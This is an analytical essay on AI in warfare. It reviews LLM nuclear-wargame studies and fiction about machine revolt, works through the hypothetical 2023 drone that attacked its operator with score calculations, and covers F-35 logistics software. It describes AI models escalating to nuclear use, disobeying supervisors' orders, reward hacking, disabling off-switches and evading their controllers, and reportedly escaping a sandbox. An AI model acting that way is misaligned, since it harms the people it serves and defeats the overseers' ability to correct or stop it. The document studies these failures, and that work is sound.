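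The models of 2024 are long obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the experiment that drew the most attention that year. The experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to nuclear attacks on cities.

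The scoring matters for understanding the results because the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for civilian deaths. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. Threats against cities earned less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models received the outcome of each turn but not the numerical values of the actions.

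At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. Sixteen games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models differed considerably:

| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
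| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with one, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with deadlines. In one of these, Claude was well ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

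No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions. Nuclear threats and strikes usually failed to deter opponents, who backed down after only a quarter of them.

### The reasons the models gave

Claude's reasoning often concerned reputation. Playing a declining power against a copy of itself, it wrote that both sides were in a dangerous spiral, but that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. It then ordered several nuclear strikes. Gemini called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait", and once wrote "we either win together or perish together" when threatening to attack cities.

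With one turn left in a game about the survival of its government, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets". The game then turned these into all-out nuclear war.

Payne's game included a rule for accidents. When a side chose an announced nuclear alert or anything more severe, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace its choice with an action up to three steps higher. Only that side learned that the change was an accident. The rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, and Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

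A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and objects that every one made matters worse. Real failures can also stop an attack, as when an order doesn't arrive. The critique is right that GPT-5.2's 14% is weak evidence of the model's willingness to start an all-out war. But the accidents don't explain most of the nuclear use, since the models also chose tactical strikes deliberately and gave reasons for them.

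The 95% figure also sounds worse than it is because it counts games rather than decisions. According to the same critique, even the most aggressive model chose nuclear use in at most 11% of its actions. An average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each independently had a one in ten chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.9³¹ = 0.96, or 96%.

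The choices weren't independent, but the example shows how a fairly uncommon action can appear in almost every long game. The action's rarity isn't very reassuring, because one nuclear strike is a catastrophe however many other decisions were peaceful.

### Later experiments with different rules

If models generally tend to escalate, they should also escalate under other rules. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let AI players describe their moves freely and set their own aims in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, so chance may explain part of the difference.

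In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a single move in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. In one version, the model's country was already certain to win, so a launch was pointless. Prompted in English, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

The language of the prompt strongly affected some models, though four launched in nearly every run in any language. Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% to zero when the prompt was in Japanese, and its reasoning mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths more often. Telling it to reason only in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, although the game was unchanged. A commander would not want advice that depends so much on an apparently harmless instruction.

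*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was much larger than either of those studies. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models advised a real nuclear-armed state by choosing among five options, with no score or opponent to beat. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

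The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' actual policies.

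| Experiment | What escalation could gain | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Territory for out-escalating the opponent | 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | Nothing fixed, then a dispute to win | None in war, then frequent |
| Touchent, already winning | A certain victory made immediate | 0–100% of runs in English, depending on the model |
| Jensen and colleagues | No score | Under 2% of answers |

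GPT-5.2 was tested in three of these experiments. It launched every time in Touchent's case where a launch would be pointless, used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, and almost never recommended using them in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but a fixed preference for using nuclear weapons would not easily explain such different results.

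### How much can such games tell us?

The wording of the scenarios may matter less than it seems, although one objection is that it pushes the models towards violence. In his first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that the side striking first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another scenario, the model was told that losing meant the end of its government and that it must consider all options. But when Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, the share of answers in which models chose a nuclear threat or strike rose by at most 8 percentage points, and by 4 for GPT-5.2. In Payne's games, the scoring and the opponent's moves may have mattered more than the wording.

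Fixed menus may also distort the results, because a real adviser can propose something that isn't listed. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it and proposed their own answer in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 28 of 72 on other nuclear policy. For 28 of these 40 proposals, at least one expert judged that the nearest listed option was the model's usual answer. Of the other twelve, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. So the menu distorted some answers, but probably not enough to reverse the findings on escalation.

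The lack of a real command structure is a harder objection to answer. In Payne's games one model acted as the whole government, with no generals to question an order, no allies to consult and no Petrov to doubt a warning. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game that tried to represent the adversary more realistically. Defence attachés from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russian side whose instructions reflected Russian institutions and limits on escalation. Such instructions could make a simulated government more plausible, but they still don't add a general who can refuse an order.

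Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models reveal how models behave, not how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson agree, but add that people and AI may make future decisions together, so the models' behaviour matters too. Payne makes a similar point. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but militaries already use such models to support decisions. This is a good reason to study the models, but the 95% figure describes only what happened in the game.

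In a wargame, a model that describes the consequences of each move can also cause escalation. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, points out that it may describe an ambiguous move as an attack, which forces the players to respond. He would use such games to find faults in AI advisers, and would let none inform policy without an auditable case that it is safe to rely on.

### Error, strategy or the rules?

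Some of the escalation resulted from error. Payne's accident rule produced two of the three all-out wars. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next also isn't following a consistent plan.

Most of the escalation in Payne's games looks like a strategy for winning those particular games. The scoring rewarded out-escalating the opponent, and Claude won all its open-ended games by doing so. A real government would care about its dead, so the objective is misspecified if anyone takes the result as advice for one. League and Dawson's experiment suggests the same, since the nuclear attacks began when they gave one side a dispute to win.

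The rules can't explain everything, because models facing the same choice behaved very differently. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models have learned from a literature that is full of threats and resolve but has much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the 2024 experiment, said in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", and that researchers don't know why. But RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes included stalemates and pauses, whereas Payne's games always produced a winner. League and Dawson propose settling the question with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing only whether it has a menu and who sets its goal.

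Payne's models often deceived their opponents, but the game allowed deception, so this isn't evidence of revolt against the people running it. Simulations of twelve models by Xu and colleagues in 2025 come closer. Fujimoto and Benz report that AI agents in these simulations launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. That is disobedience, and better reasoning did not remove it. It would count as revolt in the sense used here only if a model also kept pursuing the strike after its supervisor stepped in to stop it.

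## Revolt and malfunction in fiction about armies and factories

The Patriot and Maven never fought their operators, so the popular idea of a machine that does comes mostly from fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923, introduced the word "robot" and ends with robots ruling the world. Some later writers instead imagined machines that were still doing their jobs, or that only seemed to be malfunctioning. Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953) is about weapons that improve themselves, and his "Autofac" (1955) is about factories that won't stop producing. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers run the world economy. *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel feature Skynet, an American defence network that starts a nuclear war.

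| Work | Delegated decision | What goes wrong | Could anyone have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Nearly all work, and later the fighting of wars | The makers alter a few hundred Robots, which lead millions of others | Yes, by limiting production years earlier |
| *Second Variety* | Whom to kill, and how to build better weapons | The factories design their way around the only safeguard | Probably, while people still made the designs |
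| "Autofac" | What to make and which resources to use | The factories recognise no order to stop | Not once people had lost control of them |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Running the economy | The Machines quietly weaken their opponents | Perhaps, but almost nobody knows there is anything to stop |
| *The Terminator* and its sequel | Nuclear defence | Skynet treats people as a threat | Only before it was switched on |

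### Workers who become soldiers

In Čapek's play, an island factory makes Robots from artificial living matter, not metal, and sells them for $150 each. One Robot replaces two and a half workmen. When American workers revolt and smash the Robots, people give the Robots guns to use against the workers, and governments then buy Robots as soldiers. A newspaper in the play reports that they have killed more than 700,000 citizens in an occupied country, and Helena, the general manager's wife, assumes that their commander ordered it. If she is right, the Robots were obeying orders in their first massacre. They revolt later, when a Robot organisation tells Robots everywhere to kill all people and then return to work.

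The factory's managers disagree about the cause of the revolt. Dr Gall, the head of research, blames himself. He had secretly made a few hundred Robots more irritable and more human, because Helena hoped they would then understand people better. Busman, the business manager, replies that only one Robot in a million was altered. He blames the number of Robots, which he says was set by demand and not by the management. Both explanations seem partly right, since an altered Robot, Radius, leads the attack on the factory but could have achieved little without the millions of others. Universities had petitioned for limits on the production of Robots, but the shareholders refused, governments wanted larger armies and manufacturers kept ordering them.

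The managers also had an early sign of trouble that they couldn't interpret. Now and then a Robot would throw down what it was holding, stand still and gnash its teeth. They called this "Robot's Cramp" and assumed that it was a mechanical breakdown. They always destroyed the Robot, and so lost whatever they might have learned from it. Helena wondered whether the attacks were a sort of revolt. When Radius has one ten years later, Gall pricks him with a needle, threatens him with death and listens to his heart, but still can't say whether the cause is stubbornness, anger or revolt. The rules require Radius's destruction, but Helena spares him out of pity, and within hours he is leading the siege.

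### Weapons and factories that carry on

In Dick's *Second Variety*, the United Nations side is losing a war against the Soviet Union until it releases "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades that hunt by warmth. UN soldiers wear a wrist tab whose radiation disables any claw that comes close. The claws cannot tell friend from enemy, so they attack any soldier who loses his tab, whatever his uniform. The Tornado's crew in 2003 also depended on a small transmitter to protect them from their own side, and it failed.

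Underground factories build, repair and eventually redesign the claws, and people keep away because of the danger. The factories start making claws that look like a wounded soldier or a boy with a teddy bear, and soldiers let them into their bunkers. They also line the new types with lead, so the tabs no longer work.

Rudi, a Polish soldier, insists that the claws are "doing what they were designed to do". He is right about the killing, but the lead lining that defeats the soldiers' protective tabs is harder to classify. A factory that improves its weapons by counting kills would treat every protected soldier as a missed target and might add lead because its objective was misspecified. But the tabs were also the soldiers' only means of holding the claws back, so defeating them looks like revolt. The story supports both readings, and neither requires the machines to hate humans.

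In Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety", two American soldiers say that if their side had not invented the killing machines called claws, the Russians would have. American officials now give a similar reason for building lethal autonomous weapons. By the time anyone wants to stop the claws, it is hard to tell who is on which side. Klaus, a machine posing as a survivor, shoots a human named Rudi and says he took him for a machine. Major Hendricks then gives Tasso, a claw he believes is a woman, the last rocket and the signal that will guide it to his government's base on the Moon. In a remark reprinted on the website Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick described his theme as the question of who is human and who only appears to be.

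In "Autofac", people set up a network of automatic factories before or during a world war, and it decides what survivors need and delivers it by truck. Five years later the survivors want to take over production before the factories use up the planet's resources, but they have no way to give the network orders. They destroy a delivery, and the truck requests an identical one. They then pretend that the milk is disgusting and receive a complaints form, on which they write that the product is "thoroughly pizzled". The network responds to this nonsense by sending a representative, a machine that can talk but can't reason about concepts. The survivors fail to persuade it to shut the network down.

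These factories are more like a missile that nobody can recall than like rebels. They hide nothing and mostly serve their customers well. Their designers told them to supply people but set no condition for handing production back, or at least none that the survivors can meet. The survivors eventually get neighbouring factories to fight over scarce materials, but then discover that one of the ruined factories is sending out "seeds" that grow into miniature factories. Andrew Critch's production web, a scenario in which automated firms supply one another, has a similar problem.

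### A defence network that won't be switched off

In the first *Terminator* film, a soldier from the future explains only that a defence computer came to see all people as a threat. In *Terminator 2*, the United States takes people out of its strategic defence decisions and gives the job to Skynet, which learns quickly and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home.

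This is the clearest revolt of the five, because the operators try to correct the system and it acts to defeat them. Skynet also deliberately starts the kind of exchange that Scharre fears automated systems could start by accident. The films are vague about Skynet's reasons, so a viewer could also see a misspecified objective, since a system ordered to keep the country's defences running might count its own shutdown as an attack. The distinction matters little to the heroes of the sequel, who go after Cyberdyne, the company that will build Skynet, and its engineer Miles Dyson before the system exists.

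### Errors that weren't errors

In "The Evitable Conflict", four computers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions by 2052. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small mistakes. LitCharts' study guide to *I, Robot* lists them: a Mexican canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almadén are producing too little and a hydroponics plant is laying off staff. According to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, the Machines tell Byerley, "The matter admits of no explanation." Engineers cannot find the fault by themselves because earlier computers helped design the Machines. An essay in Deseret News (2026) introduces the plot by saying the Machines are starting to "glitch", which is how it looks to Byerley.

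But the losses keep falling on members of the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects its members are disobeying the Machines to discredit them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, thinks the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose. Their first law forbids them to harm a human being, and she believes they have extended it to humanity as a whole. Since humanity depends on them, in her view, they do a little harm to the people who might remove them, and keep quiet about it to avoid resistance.

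Byerley therefore has three explanations for the same events: a fault, sabotage or a deliberate policy. Suppose that Society members run one in ten large firms, and that the Machines' mistakes damage five firms, all run by members. If the mistakes fell at random, the chance of this would be

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

That makes random faults very unlikely, but it doesn't help Byerley choose between sabotage and policy, because members would suffer under both. Records would show whether a manager followed the instructions exactly. If the manager did and output still fell, the instructions were bad and the manager isn't a saboteur. Engineers could then give a Machine the same problem twice, changing only whether the manager belongs to the Society. An ordinary fault should produce bad instructions both times, whereas a policy of weakening the Society should produce them only when the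 manager is a member.

Even this test could mislead them. A Machine that had learned from biased records might give members worse instructions without planning to, and one that was hiding a plan might recognise the test and answer identically both times. Engineers who can't inspect the design would struggle to rule out either possibility. This story is the most useful of the five for anyone investigating a real failure, because it shows that a purposeful act can look like a fault from outside. People can also mistake a fault for a purposeful act, as some observers may have done with the drone strikes on Kyiv in December 2026.

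Calvin doesn't mind what the Machines are doing. She argues that economic forces always controlled humanity's future, and that the Machines at least prevent wars and shortages. But if she has understood them correctly, this is a benevolent revolt, because the Machines are working to keep people from ever correcting them.

### Does killer-robot fiction distort policy?

Essays in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) examine how fiction and imagination shape people's understanding of real weapons. The editors write in their introduction that fully autonomous weapons beyond human control are still largely a conceptual possibility. They also complain that the public pictures drones and missiles and pays too little attention to computer viruses and other digital attacks.

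Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English, argues in her chapter that describing weapons as leaping from the pages of science fiction makes machines look like agents with minds of their own. The debate then shifts from the governments and companies that pay for, sell and use the machines to what the machines might decide. She cites senior American defence officials, who have discussed a "Terminator conundrum". General Paul Selva spoke in 2016 of "a Terminator without a conscience", and Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to the Terminators".

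Heffernan blames people who read the stories literally, not the stories. These include AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who objects that the *Terminator* films misrepresent how AI works. She thinks he misses the point as badly as the generals do, because the films are about a society that spends its money on weapons and surveillance while people sleep in the street. Čapek had the same trouble with his critics. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he replied to a public discussion of the play in London that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

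Heffernan's argument about responsibility is strong, since people made the choices that mattered most at Minab and in Zaporizhzhia. Her evidence that fiction changes policy is much weaker. The quotations show that officials use the films as shorthand, but not that any of them bought or banned a weapon because of the films. One example even counts against her claim, since Steve Olsen, of the US Navy's mine warfare office, mentioned a Terminator "going crazy" to explain why the Navy was taking precautions. Heffernan also attributes the push for autonomous weapons almost entirely to arms-trade profits and leaves out practical reasons such as the jamming in Ukraine.

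Others treat such stories as useful warnings. Bächle and Bareis describe how armed forces use invented futures to inform real decisions, a form of "red teaming". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, dislikes the *Terminator* comparison but helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, which he considers more realistic. The novelist Octavia Butler said she wrote about the future by taking problems people were neglecting and giving them about 30 years to grow into disasters, but she denied that this let her predict anything.

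Butler seems right that a story can suggest a failure to look for but can't show how likely that failure is. *Second Variety* is a good reason to ask whether a system that redesigns itself could come to treat a safeguard as an obstacle, and "Autofac" is a good reason to ask who will be able to stop a system after its owners are gone. Even Skynet suggests a useful test, which is to see what a system does when someone tries to switch it off. The stories do harm when people mistake them for evidence that such failures have already happened, as many did in 2023 with a story about a drone that attacked its operator.

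## The 2023 story of the drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had killed its operator. Many news outlets reported that the simulation had taken place, but Hamilton then admitted that nobody had run it. The story still deserves attention because the drone attacks as a result of a misspecified objective, which is simple enough to work out on paper.

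### What Hamilton said, and what he took back

The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, covers Hamilton's talk in its summary, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" In his story, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. The drone got points for destroying sites, so it missed out on points whenever the operator refused. It killed the operator because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

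Hamilton was a test pilot who worked on F-16s that can dogfight by themselves, and he told the story as something his own side had done ("We were training it in simulation"), so it isn't surprising that reporters believed him. Task & Purpose wrote that a drone had turned on its operator during a simulated mission. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) recounts that the Guardian ran the story on 1 June and news outlets around the world picked it up.

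On 2 June the society added a correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said his comments "were meant to be anecdotal", although that word usually describes real events, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. An Instagram video posted the same day as the correction still claimed that a drone in training "had a mind of its own", as Tuquero (2023) found in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*.

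The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* questioned the denial, since a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton would have known, and he said, "We've never run that experiment," adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped create Project Maven, disagreed, saying "It couldn't have happened" in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023).

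### Ten points for every missile site

Suppose that the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds 100 sites, and the operator approves 60 of them.

Obeying the operator: 60 × 10 = 600 points

Ignoring the vetoes: 100 × 10 = 1,000 points

The drone loses 400 points because of the vetoes and gains none for respecting them. If it could fire after a "no", it would have no reason to attack the operator. So in Hamilton's story a "no" presumably blocks the shot, and the drone can earn the full 1,000 points only by preventing further vetoes, which it does by killing the operator.

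The trainers now subtract 500 points for harming the operator. Killing him then earns 1,000 − 500 = 500, which is less than the 600 for obedience. Destroying the tower still earns 1,000. The trainers can penalize that too, but the drone could still earn 1,000 by flying behind a hill where the radio signal doesn't reach.

Even the first penalty can fail. If the operator vetoes *v* sites, getting rid of the veto gains the drone 10*v* points, so a penalty of 500 works only while *v* is below 50. With 60 vetoes, the drone earns 400 points by obeying and 500 by killing the operator, so the penalty fails when the operator is being most careful. A penalty above 1,000 would fix this but wouldn't protect the tower.

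*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the general problem. When designers penalise one behaviour, a program that searches for the highest score will often move to the most similar behaviour that isn't penalised. In the article's example, a program's goal is human happiness. Its designers forbid it to give people heroin, so it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on the banned list, and later to paying humans to administer heroin.

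This depends on the designers being unable to list every option. In noughts and crosses they could forbid the centre square and know that no other square is nearly equivalent, but a battlefield has far too many ways to lose a radio signal for them to forbid each one. Patching single behaviours also doesn't fix the original mistake of giving the drone points for destroying a site whether or not its operator wants it destroyed.

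### Changing the score instead

A better score would give points only for sites the operator has approved. Killing the operator or destroying the tower would then earn nothing, because no approvals could arrive. But the drone could still earn points by misleading the operator, such as by sending pictures that make a harmless site look dangerous.

| What the drone does | Original score | With 500 off for harming the operator | Points for approved sites only |
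|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Kills the operator | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Misleads the operator into approving every site | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The designers could instead compensate the drone for each veto, but *Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains why the right amount is hard to set. With 5 points per veto, obedience earns 600 + 40 × 5 = 800, which is still less than 1,000. With 15 points, obedience earns 1,200, and the drone does best by proposing sites that it expects the operator to refuse. Only 10 points makes it indifferent to vetoes. This amount is easy to calculate when every site is worth the same, but in most real tasks nobody knows what the forbidden action would have earned.

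The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when software could block such attacks, for example with a geofence, a boundary outside which the weapon can't fire. This is a good question, since no number of points would let the drone override a block. A tight boundary around the enemy's missile sites would protect both the operator and the tower. This approach also resembles Arbital's advice to list what a system may do instead of what it may not. But a geofence wouldn't stop the drone from flying out of radio range and then destroying vetoed sites inside the boundary.

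A separate kill switch, which The War Zone also suggested, has a similar weakness. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that installing one is easy, and that the hard part is training a machine that doesn't learn to avoid it. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a very small version of the problem at the AI company DeepMind. A simulated agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One cell on the direct route has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the run, which lasts up to 100 steps. A detour takes it over a button that disables the stop. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 20, the average scores are

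direct route: 0.5 × (50 − 10) + 0.5 × (−100) = −30

detour: 50 − 20 = 30.

Disabling the stop is therefore the best plan. Leike and colleagues also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what they actually wanted. On this and similar tasks, two learning programs did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one. The researchers had expected this, because neither program had any mechanism for dealing with a difference between the two scores.

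### What would have to be true of the drone

The drone in the story has to plan ahead using some model of its operator. At a minimum, it must have learned that vetoes stop when the operator dies. It could learn this by trial and error, without anything like human understanding, if it happened to hit the operator in some practice runs and scored higher in those. But the programmers would first have had to put an operator and a tower into the simulation, make both destructible, and connect them to the vetoes. Programmers who did all that would probably have thought of the danger, though the story implies they hadn't.

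The score must also not depend on whether the drone obeys orders, and the drone must be free to act on what it has learned. Hamilton's account is confusing about this freedom. If the drone needed a "go" before each shot, killing the operator would leave it unable to earn points. The story works only if the drone can fire unless told not to, which puts the human on the loop rather than in it. Some real weapons work this way, such as a Patriot in automatic mode or a drone that carries on alone when jamming cuts its link. Designers could remove much of the incentive to attack the operator by requiring approval for each shot, but the weapon would then be useless whenever the enemy jammed its link.

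The target-recognition software in fielded drones meets almost none of these conditions. It doesn't compare plans or predict what its operator will do, and it doesn't collect points during a flight because scoring took place in training. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so their operators couldn't veto a strike during the flight. A drone like that could kill its own operator by mistaking him for a target, but not because he had vetoed a strike.

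Newer general-purpose agents come much closer. An agent built on a language model can make plans with many steps and reason about what its supervisors will do. Its freedom to act depends on the tools and permissions they give it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests in which such agents earned high scores while failing hidden safety goals. In the summer of 2026, two experimental OpenAI agents escaped a sealed test environment and hacked another company, according to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). Shanahan's "couldn't have happened" was reasonable about the drones of 2023, but it would be risky to say about a weapon controlled by one of these agents.

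### An engineering mistake or a small revolt?

Paul Scharre told DefenseScoop that learning programs usually surprise people by following their directions literally or exploiting a flaw in how they are scored. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so it never lost. On this reading, the problem with Hamilton's drone is a badly written scoring rule, which any competent engineer would fix.

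Wood, who studies the ethics of war, likewise thinks that such a result would be an ordinary test failure. He compares it to a software error in 2007 that shut down the navigation and other systems of six F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. The aircraft got home, and engineers soon corrected the error. A drone that fired on its operator in a test would fail the Pentagon's review. Wood worries that developers will hide such failures if each one causes an outcry.

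He is right about the value of openness, but the F-22 is a poor comparison because its date-line error would appear whether or not anyone was testing the aircraft. A system that can detect when it is being watched may pass its tests and behave differently afterwards, as Leike and colleagues warn, citing diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. Engineers also can't simply remove the ability that makes the drone dangerous because, as Wood observes, armies want autonomous weapons that can find a way around an obstacle.

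Stuart Russell had described the other reading several years before Hamilton's talk, in an online argument with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, with "no hatred, no desire for power". If working against correction is enough for revolt, then pressing the button is a revolt, and about the simplest one possible.

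LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. The neuroscientist Tony Zador added that attacking people is seldom the best plan because they may retaliate. In the drone example, if attacking the tower carried a 40% chance of losing the drone to retaliation before it had destroyed anything, the expected score would be 0.6 × 1,000 = 600, no better than obeying. Retaliation would make attacking the worse option only if it were likely enough, and a drone that could cut the link unnoticed would face little risk of it.

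Part of this disagreement is about words. "Design error" describes the cause of the behaviour and "revolt" describes the behaviour itself, so both can be true of the same drone. Hamilton's drone revolts in the sense used here, because it keeps attacking sites its operator has refused to approve and defeats the operator's attempts to stop it. But it never resists its trainers. Its behaviour changes when they change the score, though not as they hoped, and to that extent it is still a faulty machine that people can repair.

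A comment under Arbital's article shows how easily people can talk past each other on this. The commenter agrees that adding penalties to a bad score is hopeless, but tends to say it won't be a problem because sensible designers will therefore not try it. The article treats the same difficulty as a serious worry, though the commenter writes, "It's not clear if we disagree."

There is also the factual question of how often competent people give powerful systems the wrong objective and whether they can correct it in time. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when problems appeared. Russell replied that this proved his point, because capable engineers had chosen the wrong objective for a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, but its software couldn't foresee the correction and try to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, suspected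 that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not, given how much harm failure could do. People who agree on every fact about the drone can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

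## Automated supply and production: the F-35 logistics system and the production web

An F-35 fighter in working order can still count as unfit to fly if a computer file about one of its parts is missing. The file belongs in the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which Lockheed Martin, the jet's main manufacturer, developed to track parts, order spares, schedule maintenance and plan missions. ALIS's failures are less dramatic than a drone attacking its operator, but they have happened. The larger failures people fear from automated industry, in which factories and firms escape human direction, so far exist only in scenarios.

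### How a missing file grounds a jet

Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) visited five American F-35 bases and spoke to more than 160 users of ALIS. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes how the system works. In flight, the jet stores maintenance data on a portable memory device that crews call the "brick". After landing, maintainers load the data onto a squadron server. The data then goes to a national server and on to a single central computer owned by Lockheed Martin.

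Certain parts have an electronic record showing, among other things, how much longer they can be used. Before a flight, the aircraft must be electronically "complete", meaning ALIS holds the records for all its installed parts. If a record is missing, corrupt or wrong, ALIS signals that the jet should stay on the ground, even when the maintainers know the part is sound and correctly fitted.

The rule is sensible in itself, since a worn-out part can kill a pilot and ALIS has no way to examine the part directly. But it works only if the records arrive with the parts. In June 2018 one base received 263 spare parts, and 213 of them, or 81%, came without electronic records. Suppose that maintainers fit parts from that delivery before anyone supplies the missing records, and that the gaps are random. The chance that the jet stays electronically complete is then

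one new part: 50/263 = 0.19, or 19%

two new parts: 0.19² = 0.036, or 3.6%

three new parts: 0.19³ = 0.007, or 0.7%.

Staff filled many of the gaps before flights, so the real odds were better. But if the records are this poor, a rule that requires every record to be right will still ground many mechanically sound aircraft.

Squadron leaders could overrule ALIS and fly a jet that it had marked as unfit, though how often they did so depended on the base and the type of part. At one base, users said leaders commonly let a jet fly with more than 20 missing or inaccurate records. This was a better kind of review than Lavender's approvers could offer, because a mechanic can inspect the part on the aircraft.

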